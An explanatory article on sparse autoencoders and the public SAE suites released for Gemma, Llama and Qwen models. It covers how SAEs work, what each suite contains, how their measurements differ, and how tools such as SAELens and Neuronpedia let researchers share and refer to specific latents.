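# Public sparse autoencoder suites such as Gemma Scope as shared reference artifacts

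## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why do researchers share them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. People can often describe what one of these directions represents in a short phrase, but they can seldom do this for the raw values of the network's activity. SAEs therefore became a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs. Training SAEs takes a lot of computing power, and several groups have published large collections of trained SAEs, called suites, that anyone can download: Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, Fudan University's Llama Scope, and releases from the research group EleutherAI.

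### Activations and where they sit

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) part. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the MLP part works on each position separately. Both parts take their input from a running sum and add their output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it equals the token's original list plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It may contain a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

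An activation is the list of numbers at one point inside the model while it processes one token. Researchers mostly train SAEs at three points in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP adds its output. A layer number such as "layer 12" therefore doesn't fully specify which activations an SAE was trained on.

### Why researchers looked past single neurons

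A neuron, a single unit inside an MLP, can be hard to interpret, even though it is the obvious place to start. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a reader learns very little from knowing that it is active. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and the leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread across many neurons. ("Feature" here means a concept that researchers suppose the model represents.) These directions overlap, but the scheme can still work if only a few features are present at any one time. This sparsity also gives researchers a chance of recovering the features, because a short list of neuron activations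 cannot otherwise determine a much longer list of feature values.

Several researchers reopened this argument in late 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in one open model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron values in another model to zero on every pass, and the model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) rose by only 2.9%. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues grant that some neurons are polysemantic. A reply, *LLMs are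 not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models at the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within Gemma 3, the share of neurons that a model must keep falls with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token grows about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest.

So the 2023 case against neurons looks weaker than it did, at least for the MLP. This matters less for the residual stream, which has no neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Its individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, and researchers need another way to find meaningful directions there.

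### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers and computes a strength for each of $M$ latents. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

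$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The number of latents $M$, called the SAE's width, is much larger than $n$; 16,384 and 131,072 are typical values. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $\mathbf{d}_1, \dots, \mathbf{d}_M$, are the directions, and together they form the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero.

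Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for a learned unit of the SAE and "feature" for a concept in the language model, whereas *Llama Scope* (2024) calls the learned units features. The distinction is worth keeping because researchers have to test whether a given latent corresponds to anything the model represents, and using one word for both tends to make people assume that it does.

Training adjusts the two matrices and the biases to make a loss small:

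$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes decompositions that use too many latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Reducing one term tends to increase the other.

The early SAEs took $\sigma$ to be a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and took $S$ to be the sum of the strengths (the L1 norm). This penalty grows with the size of the strengths as well as their number, so training shrinks every strength towards zero and the reconstruction suffers. The ReLU causes a related problem if the encoder's raw output for some latent is high when a feature is present but also slightly above zero on many tokens where it is absent. The ReLU keeps those small positive values, so the latent is active on tokens where it shouldn't be.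 Lowering the bias removes them, but then the SAE underestimates the strength whenever the feature is present.

Two newer rules separate the decision about which latents are on from the estimate of how strongly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest. No penalty is necessary, since the count is fixed in advance. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, brought to SAEs, gives each latent $i$ its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

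$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta_i}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the number of active latents can vary from token to token. The penalty $S$ is the number of active latents. This count is hard to train on because a small change to a threshold usually leaves it the same, which gives gradient descent no signal. But the average loss over many activations changes smoothly with the threshold, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the values that fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

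In tests on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents, and often slightly better. Human raters found latents from both kinds about equally easy to interpret.

### A small example

This example uses an activation with three numbers, $\mathbf{x} = (2, 2, 1)$, and an SAE with five latents. To keep the arithmetic short, the biases are zero, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and every latent has a threshold of 0.5.

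| Latent | Direction | Raw encoder output | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −2.0 | 0 |

Two latents are active. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = 2.8 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.0 \times (0, 0, 1) = (1.68,\ 2.24,\ 1).$$

What remains is $(0.32, -0.24, 0)$, with a squared length of 0.16. A TopK rule with $K = 2$ would give the same answer.

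With a plain ReLU, latent 3 would also be active, at 0.4, and the reconstruction would be exact. If the loss includes a penalty of $\lambda = 0.25$ for each active latent, two latents give a loss of $0.16 + 0.50 = 0.66$ and three give $0.75$, so the sparser description is better. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the losses are 0.36 and 0.30, so the fuller description is better. The activation doesn't determine the right $\lambda$, so someone has to choose it, and that choice determines whether latent 3 appears in the description of this token.

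### Measuring what the SAE loses

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. It is 2 in the example, which covers only one token. Real SAEs often have an L0 between ten and a few hundred.

One measure of the error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared error divided by what that error would be if every guess were the average activation. If the average activation in the example were zero, the FVU on that token would be $0.16/9$, or about 1.8%. Another measure is how much the language model's loss rises when researchers run it on ordinary text and replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction partway through the computation. A higher loss means the model is worse at predicting the next token.

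FVU and the rise in loss can give different results because FVU treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not later layers depend on them. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly comparable across the three points in a layer, but loss consistently rose more for the residual stream. They suggest this is because later layers receive all their information about earlier ones through the stream, whereas one MLP or attention output is a small part of the total.

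The scale used to report the rise in loss also matters. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on a common metric that compares the rise with the one caused by setting the activation to zero. They thought this score made the SAE look better than it was, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They therefore used training compute as the scale instead, and found that GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in performed only as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They also note that an SAE can have low error and few active latents without finding anything interesting. An infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct perfectly with one latent at a time, yet reveal no structure.

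Suites often also include transcoders, a variant of the SAE. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed them in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to trace computations through the MLP. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder architecture as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore approximates the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE approximates the activations at a single point in the model.

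### Labels and their scores

Training an SAE produces directions but doesn't name them. Even a narrow SAE has tens of thousands of latents, too many to name by hand, so researchers use a language model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) show a model some passages on which a latent is active and some on which it is not, and use the model's explanation of the difference as the label. They then give a model the label and a shuffled list of passages, and score the label by how well the model picks out the passages on which the latent is active. They found that latents active on fewer tokens tend to score better.

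In an older method, the model predicts from the label alone how strong the latent will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. Both kinds of score are called auto-interpretation scores.

A label can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word stop" did well on an earlier automated score because it covers every case where the unit fires, and the score included little penalty for covering many cases where it doesn't. I expect a sorting test to have the same weakness whenever the inactive passages are chosen at random, since few of them will contain the word "stop".

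Such labels also describe only when a latent is active, not how it affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap give an example using a neuron rather than a latent. The neuron pushes the model towards the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but the automated description of when it fires does not mention John.

### The cost of training, and what sharing leaves open

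Training an SAE requires activations, which researchers collect by running the language model over billions of tokens of text. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their largest SAE. The SAE itself is also large. With activations of 3,500 numbers and 131,072 latents, its two matrices hold over 900 million parameters. Wider SAEs need more text as well as more parameters. Some of the computation may be wasted, because some latents stop firing during training and never recover. In one earlier SAE, only 12 million of the 34 million latents kept firing, though better training methods have since sharply reduced the share that stop.

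All of this produces one SAE for one point in one layer. A researcher who wants to follow a computation through the model needs SAEs at every layer, and probably at several values of $\lambda$, since researchers haven't agreed on the right one. Gemma Scope alone took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. McDougall and colleagues note that older techniques take little compute by comparison. These include probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and steering vectors (directions added to an activation to change the model's behaviour). Few university groups could afford to train a full suite, and there would be little point in each group training its own.

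A group that downloads a suite gets the learned directions and also inherits its creators' decisions about where in the model to train, on what text, how many latents to use and how heavily to penalize each active latent. Other groups using the same files inherit the same decisions, so their results are easier to compare, even if the groups haven't agreed on how to make an SAE, check it or report results from it. Laboratory sciences distinguish between a reference material, which is a sample with known properties that many laboratories can measure, and an operating standard, which is a written rule for carrying out the measurement. Public SAE suites look more like reference materials, which raises the question of whether a shared object can replace an agreed procedure.

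## Which suites have been released, and what does each contain?

The main public suites cover three families of open models: Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Some suites are documented much more fully than others.

### Two suites for Gemma

Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024 for the Gemma 2 models. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at the three usual sites (attention, MLP and residual stream) in every layer of the 2B and 9B base models. A base model has only learned to predict text, while a chat model has had further training to respond to users. They trained two widths at each site, with 16,384 and 65,536 latents in the 2B model and 16,384 and 131,072 in the 9B model. The 2B model has 26 layers and the 9B has 42, so this comes to 156 + 252 = 408 SAEs, which is most of the "more than 400" in the main release. Lieberum and colleagues published several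 versions of each at different sparsity levels, for a total of over 2,000 SAEs. The main release contains more than 30 million latents, though many probably overlap.

The 27B model has SAEs at only three layers, all on the residual stream. SAEs with a million latents exist at only three layers of each smaller model. At one middle layer of each smaller model, Gemma Scope also includes SAEs with widths from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, each double the last. Their sparsity coefficients are matched so researchers can study the effect of width by itself. One set of transcoders covers the 2B model. At the same L0, these raised the model's loss more than the SAEs on the MLP output did, the reverse of what Dunefsky and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible reasons, including errors in one of the two implementations.

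The training text came from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Gemma 1, the previous generation. The narrowest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. Lieberum and colleagues found that, of the kinds of text they tested, the SAEs did worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English.

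Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk before training the SAEs. For the 9B model, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer take up about 100 tebibytes. Storing them was still much cheaper than running the language model again for each new SAE. In total, they used about 15% as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B did.

Gemma Scope also includes SAEs for three layers of the 9B chat model. Their training text was the same pretraining documents wrapped in Gemma's chat markers, with no real conversations. In tests on 1,024 responses from the chat model, splicing in the base-model SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than splicing in the dedicated ones, although the gap in FVU was larger. Someone studying the chat model can therefore often use the base-model SAEs, with some loss of accuracy.

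The Gemma Scope files have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and adapt them with credit. Gemma 2 itself has a custom licence. The main goal stated in the paper is to "help the broader safety and interpretability communities advance our understanding of interpretability". The announcement adds a more competitive aim, to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research".

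McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B parameters, in both base and chat versions. Every layer has SAEs at the same three sites, plus transcoders, in widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents and at two sparsity levels. Four layers in each model, spaced from 25% to 85% of the way through, have a larger selection, with up to a million latents on the residual stream. These layers also have some SAEs that differ only in their random seed.

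Some models in the suite span several layers, because a feature may be spread across layers and a single-layer SAE would then find only part of it. A crosscoder learns from the residual stream at four layers together. Each of its latents reads from one layer and can help reconstruct that layer and later ones. Cross-layer transcoders predict the outputs of all the language model's MLPs from their inputs. Their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, and McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the 270M and 1B models.

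The training recipe also changed. The sparsity penalty now pushes each SAE towards a chosen L0, and a second penalty discourages latents that fire very often. With a strong version of this second penalty, no latent was active on more than 10% of tokens. The recipe also includes a Matryoshka loss, which requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the rest. This is meant to reduce absorption, where a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general latent should cover.

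McDougall and colleagues trained the SAEs for the base models on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data. For the chat models, they trained the finished base-model SAEs further on user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with responses generated by Gemma. They report that the whole project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and training over a trillion parameters. The licence is again CC-BY-4.0.

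The documents for Gemma Scope 2 don't fully agree. The paper lists L0 values of 10 and 100 for the SAEs that cover every layer, and 10, 50 and 150 for the four selected layers. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* groups them into "small" (10–20), "medium" (30–60) and "big" (90–150). In the model card for the 4B chat model (the description that accompanies the files), McDougall and colleagues call the top band "large" and start it at 60. The card also says one folder's SAEs were trained on the 270M base model, which looks like a leftover from a template, and its sample code requests layer 12 from a folder that, according to the paper, holds layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. These slips are small, and each SAE's configuration file states its exact L0. Quoting that value is safer than reporting only "the medium SAE", which gives a range.

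In its post about the release, Google says it hopes researchers will use the suite to "debug emergent model behaviors" and to audit AI agents. By then the Google DeepMind team had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", but it still hoped the suite would be useful to others.

### Three groups working on Llama

Llama 3.1 8B has SAEs from three groups. The most complete set is *Llama Scope*, which researchers at Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes published in October 2024. It has 256 SAEs for the base model, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions and two widths (32,768 and 131,072). The 64 at one of the four positions are transcoders, which are not strictly SAEs.

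The Fudan group trained its SAEs with a TopK rule that kept 50 latents per token, then replaced the rule with a fixed threshold chosen so that 50 latents are active on average. The published SAEs therefore work like JumpReLU ones. Under TopK, a latent can be off merely because 50 others are stronger, so the group preferred a threshold, which treats each latent independently. The change made almost no difference to reconstruction quality.

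Unlike Google, they also generated activations during training and discarded them after use, so they needed no large store. One NVIDIA A100 GPU is therefore enough to train an SAE on an 8B model, which makes the work feasible for a university. However, the language model has to process the text again for each additional SAE width.

The group trained the SAEs on SlimPajama, a public dataset, with each document cut to 1,024 tokens. When tested on the last 1,024 tokens of 8,192-token documents, the SAEs had 12% higher reconstruction error than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. The residual-stream SAEs showed no significant degradation on the chat version of the model except at the final layer. The group hoped that open SAEs would become "a common language for researchers to communicate and share insights across the field" and would save other groups from repeating the training.

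EleutherAI published several sets with much shorter documentation. All of them use a sample of about 8.5 billion tokens from RedPajama v2, another public dataset. The set for the older Llama 3 8B covers the residual stream, but according to its card, only the SAE for layer 24 has finished training. The others are early checkpoints, or copies saved partway through training, and the last upload was at 7,000 steps. Comparing layer 24 with another layer in this set therefore also means comparing a finished SAE with an unfinished one.

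EleutherAI has released two sets for Llama 3.1 8B. Their file names include "32x" and "64x", which would mean 131,072 and 262,144 latents if these are multiples of the model's activation width of 4,096. EleutherAI trained the wider set with MultiTopK, a loss from Gao and colleagues that lets users choose the number of active latents after training. The narrower set's card lists an MIT licence, which places very few conditions on reuse. None of the three cards explains what the SAEs are for or reports a reconstruction error or an auto-interpretation score, so users have to measure the SAEs' quality before relying on them.

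The third group, the interpretability company Goodfire, released the weights of two SAEs in January 2025, one for layer 19 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and one for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* gives L0 values of 91 and 121. Goodfire trained both SAEs on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It also used them to run its commercial interface, and said it released them to "accelerate progress in interpretability research".

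Goodfire was particularly interested in steering models by strengthening or weakening single latents. To judge quality, it steered the model towards behaviours such as talking like a pirate and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score the responses. These scores can miss obvious damage. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while steering it towards pirate speech. At the strongest setting they describe, every factual claim in the answer was wrong, but the score stayed high. They also found that narrower and sparser SAEs than usual are better for steering, but expected them to be worse for classifying text, so an SAE designed for one purpose may be a poor choice for another.

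Goodfire also edited its dictionaries before release. McGrath and colleagues removed about 30% of the latents in the 8B SAE and 3.5% of those in the 70B SAE. These figures include both latents the company considered harmful and dead ones that no longer fire, so they don't show how much of the 30% was removed for safety. Most of the harmful latents concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which reflected the conversations in the training data. Goodfire mentions the removal on the 8B model's card and invites safety researchers to request access to the missing latents.

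The removals make the public file weaker evidence about the model. If a search for a latent about violent crime finds nothing, Goodfire may have removed that latent before release. Removing a working latent also removes its contribution to the reconstruction, so errors are probably larger on the kinds of text that Goodfire considered harmful, which safety researchers may especially want to study. Goodfire had an understandable reason for the edit, but users can't correct for it without a list of the removed latents.

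### Qwen-Scope and other releases of 2026

The largest addition in 2026 is *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which has 14 groups of SAEs for seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. Every layer of each model has two SAEs, for a total of 544. The SAEs cover only the residual stream and use TopK with 50 or 100 active latents. All the models except the 27B one are base models.

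Two of the seven models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. For these two, the SAEs with 32,000 latents keep 50 active and those with 128,000 keep 100. Width and sparsity change together, so a user can't tell from these files alone which one causes a difference. The SAEs for the other five models have the same width at both sparsity levels, which makes the effect of sparsity easier to isolate.

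The training text came from Alibaba's own pretraining data. Deng and colleagues left out activations with extremely large values because these made training unstable. The SAEs may do badly on such outliers, which were most common in two of the Qwen3 models, especially at the first token of a sequence. In describing the training, the researchers report that very few latents were dead at the end, but they give no reconstruction errors.

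Most of the paper is about applications, with the aim of making interpretability "a practical interface for controlling, auditing, and improving LLMs". Alibaba Cloud went further in its own post, calling interpretability potentially "one of the core engines driving model evolution". One of the paper's experiments addressed a fault in which the model unexpectedly switches language. The researchers found latents that respond to Chinese, then added a term to the training loss that penalized the model for activating them in text in other languages. With the larger of two training sets, the share of responses that slipped into Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% in the 1.7B model, and from 0.96% to 0.66% in the 8B model. This is good evidence that some of the latents are useful for training, but it doesn't show how accurately the SAEs describe the rest of the model's activity.

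Qwen's terms of use are stricter than Google's. Qwen lists a custom licence on the card for one of the mixture-of-experts sets. The paper also forbids using interpretability tools to produce several kinds of harmful content, or to interfere with a model's capabilities except for scientific research. Under its terms, violators automatically lose their authorization.

Common tools already support the suite. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page lists SAEs for that model, which users can load with the SAELens software library, and Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page lets visitors browse latents. This support makes the suite easy to adopt, though it doesn't show how many groups have done so.

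Smaller releases include the Matryoshka SAEs on Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-0.8B* page, which David Chanin released in May 2026. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer model, but each SAE was trained on only 110 million tokens of coding text, less than 3% of the number used for the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs. Its creator built it to select features for training a draft model (a small model that proposes tokens for a larger one to check). The suite is therefore unsuitable as a general description of the model, even though it covers every layer.

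### The suites side by side

In the table below, a dash marks a detail that the release's main paper, announcement or card does not give.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Llama Scope | EleutherAI | Goodfire | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B; 9B chat | Gemma 3 270M to 27B, base and chat | Llama 3.1 8B base | Llama 3 8B; Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B chat; Llama 3.3 70B | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models |
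| Sites | Attention, MLP, residual; transcoders for 2B | Attention, MLP, residual; transcoders; multi-layer models | Attention, MLP, residual; transcoders | Residual (Llama 3); MLP among others (Llama 3.1) | — | Residual |
| Layers | All in 2B and 9B; three in 27B and 9B chat | All | All | Only layer 24 finished (Llama 3) | 19 (8B); 50 (70B) | All |
| Widths | 16K to 1M | 16K to 1M | 32K, 128K | 128K, 256K, going by file names | — | 32K to 128K |
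| L0 | Several per site | Targets from 10 to 150 | 50 | Adjustable in the 64x set | 91 (8B); 121 (70B) | 50, 100 |
| Activation rule | JumpReLU | JumpReLU | TopK, then a threshold | MultiTopK training in the 64x set | — | TopK |
| Training text | Gemma 1 pretraining mix | Gemma 3 pretraining mix; chats | SlimPajama | RedPajama v2 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Alibaba's pretraining data |
| Tokens per SAE | 4 to 16 billion | — | — | 8.5 billion when finished | — | — |
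| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 | — | MIT (Llama 3.1, 32x) | Llama 3.1 licence (8B) | Custom |
| Published measurements | L0, FVU, rise in loss; human and automated ratings for some | L0, FVU, rise in loss; automated scores | L0, explained variance, rise in loss; GPT-4o ratings for some | None | L0; steering scores as the method | Dead latents, in words; results on applications |

"Attention" refers to different activations in the Gemma suites and Llama Scope. In the Gemma suites, it means the combined output of the attention heads before a final matrix mixes them, while in Llama Scope it means the output of the whole attention layer. A researcher who compares "attention SAEs" across them is therefore comparing different points in the computation as well as different models.

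The reconstruction figures also can't be compared directly. Gemma Scope's FVU divides the squared error by the variation around the average activation, while Llama Scope's explained variance, as its paper defines it, divides the error by the activation's full squared length, including the part that is the same for every token. Suppose an SAE has a squared error of 1 on activations whose squared length averages 10, of which 8 comes from the average activation. Llama Scope's formula gives 90% explained, while Gemma Scope's gives an FVU of 1/2, or 50% explained. Both Google papers also note that researchers have no agreed measure of SAE quality.

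The suites also differ in how closely outsiders could reproduce them. SlimPajama, RedPajama v2 and LMSYS-Chat-1M are public, and the Fudan group also published its training code, so another laboratory could train a close equivalent of Llama Scope. Nobody outside Google or Alibaba can do the same for the Gemma and Qwen base-model SAEs, because the pretraining text is private. Other groups can still measure how those SAEs perform on text they choose, but they can't check how much the result depends on the original data.

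## How do different groups come to study the same latent?

To study the same latent, two research groups that download the same suite must also choose the same file, load it in the same way and agree on how to refer to one latent among many thousands. Groups mostly coordinate this through the file host Hugging Face, the SAELens library and the Neuronpedia website.

### From a file to a web page

Hugging Face hosts the weights, the trained numbers in an SAE's encoder and decoder. Publishers keep their own repositories there and sort the SAEs into folders. For example, Google's *gemma-scope-9b-it-res* holds the residual-stream SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Its folder for layer 20 and width 131k contains five SAEs, each in a subfolder named for its average L0 (13, 24, 43, 81 or 153).

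SAELens, a library by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, turns such a folder into a working SAE. The user enters a release name and an SAE name, and the library looks them up in a list, downloads the file and converts it to a common format. The user can then run the encoder and decoder on any activation from the right point in the language model, whichever software extracted it. Two groups with different tools can therefore use the same SAE.

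Neuronpedia gives each latent its own page. The Gemma Scope pages use 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each (about 3.1 million tokens) from a public copy of the Pile, a large text collection. Each page lists the latent's labels, the share of tokens on which it is active, and the output tokens that its direction makes most and least likely. Visitors can also test the latent on their own text, steer the model with it, or request a new label.

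*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) explains that the library and the website both come from Decode Research. This helps keep their names for SAEs consistent. It also means that one organization's choice of default reaches most people who use either service.

### Reading a latent's address

Every latent page has an address. One example is gemma-2-9b-it/20-gemmascope-res-131k/56021, which breaks down as follows.

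| Part | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | gemma-2-9b-it | The chat version of Gemma 2 9B |
| Layer | 20 | The 21st layer, because numbering starts at zero |
| Suite | gemmascope | Gemma Scope |
| Site | res | The residual stream after the layer |
| Width | 131k | 131,072 latents |
| Index | 56021 | The latent's position in the file |

A latent's index is arbitrary, so latent 56021 need not resemble latent 56020 in the same SAE or latent 56021 in any other SAE.

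Neuronpedia lists two labels for this latent: "technical terms and methodologies related to laboratory standards and testing" and "calibration, standards, testing, reference". The latent is active on 0.012% of tokens. Its direction most strongly promotes several spellings of "calibration", along with "Reference" and the French words for "procedures" and "weight", which fits both labels.

A label can't replace the address, however. Latent 4603 in Llama Scope's layer-22 SAE has a very similar label on Neuronpedia, "terms related to calibration and standards in technical contexts". It belongs to another company's model and is active about four times as often, although the two frequencies were measured on different text collections. The two latents may respond to some of the same passages, but someone would have to run both on the same text to find out.

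The address also leaves out the L0, even though five SAEs fit the rest of the description. An address without an L0 leads to the site's default, which is the file with an L0 of 81 according to this SAE's configuration entry on Neuronpedia. The addresses of other SAEs have a suffix, such as "__l0-54".

Dropping the model name causes a different mix-up. The same middle part, 20-gemmascope-res-131k, also exists for the base model, where Neuronpedia links it to a file with an L0 of 114. Someone who quotes only "20-gemmascope-res-131k/56021" could mean either of two unrelated latents. This mistake is easy to make because the base-model SAEs often work for the chat model too.

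### How one SAE became "canonical"

Gemma Scope has several SAEs for each layer and width, so most users need a default. Version 3.14.0 of the library added a fuller set of Gemma Scope SAEs and entries named "canonical", according to the change log copied in Safety's *Sae-lens*. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-mlp* defines the canonical SAE as the one with an average L0 closest to 100. It describes these SAEs as "reasonably useful for most tasks" but doesn't explain the choice of 100.

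The card links to the exact list, which is in a SAELens code file as it was on 22 October 2024. So Google published the rule in words, but the SAELens maintainers keep the list that determines which file a user gets.

The example follows the rule. Of the five L0 values for the chat model, 81 is the closest to 100. For the base model at the same layer and width, Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res* lists eight values (11, 19, 34, 53, 62, 114, 221 and 276), of which 114 is the closest. The default pages use the files with these two values.

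The rule for choosing a "canonical" SAE considers only L0, so the label isn't a judgement of quality. L0 can still vary across layers, because the rule can only pick from the SAEs that exist. At width 131k in the 9B base model, the default at layer 0 has an L0 of 41 on Neuronpedia, while the default at layer 7 has an L0 of 119. Some of the differences a researcher finds between these two layers may come from this gap, because the layer 7 SAE typically uses many more latents to describe each activation.

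Even so, researchers now treat the canonical SAEs as fixed test objects. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), which tests matching on material including theorem statements and computer programs, reports its main results for the layer-20 SAE with an L0 of 114. It calls this SAE "the canonical release" and says it is the one with explanations on the website. A canonical SAE is also the first example in the library's documentation, so many newcomers probably see one first.

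The name "canonical" can still confuse people. A GitHub user, SleepyLan, thought that a canonical SAE for Gemma 2 2B had only 2,304 latents, while the label file had about 16,000, and asked for a matching set. The user had apparently read the wrong dimension of the decoder matrix. The SAE has 16,384 latents, each with a direction made up of 2,304 numbers, so the labels would have matched. "Canonical" only means that one SAE was selected from several, but the user had taken it to mean a reduced selection of latents.

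Gemma Scope 2 has no canonical SAEs. Instead, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* recommends the medium L0 band.

### Who uses the shared files

The methods sections of at least six papers from April to November 2026 report experiments on Gemma Scope or Gemma Scope 2, and four of those papers also used Llama Scope. This count is a minimum and can't show what share of SAE research depends on the suites. Methods sections are more direct evidence of use than citation counts, since a paper can cite a suite without loading any of its files. Download counts are not available for the Gemma Scope chat-model repository, the Gemma Scope 2 landing page or EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, because Hugging Face doesn't track them there.

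Some researchers use the suites across many models. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) covers seven language models, using Gemma Scope 2 for three, Llama Scope for one and older public SAEs for the rest. In the 4B Gemma model it analyses layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, the four for which Gemma Scope 2 offers a larger selection of SAEs. The contents of a suite probably influence which parts of a model people study.

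Other papers use a suite as a point of comparison. *MMDiff* trains SAEs on a model that handles both images and text, and compares them with Gemma Scope's 16k SAEs to look for differences between that model and Gemma. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) scores two sizes of Gemma Scope SAE alongside five kinds of its own. Smaller public collections serve a similar purpose. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) includes 108 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B (two designs, three widths and three layers, with six training runs of each combination) alongside hundreds of new ones trained with SAELens.

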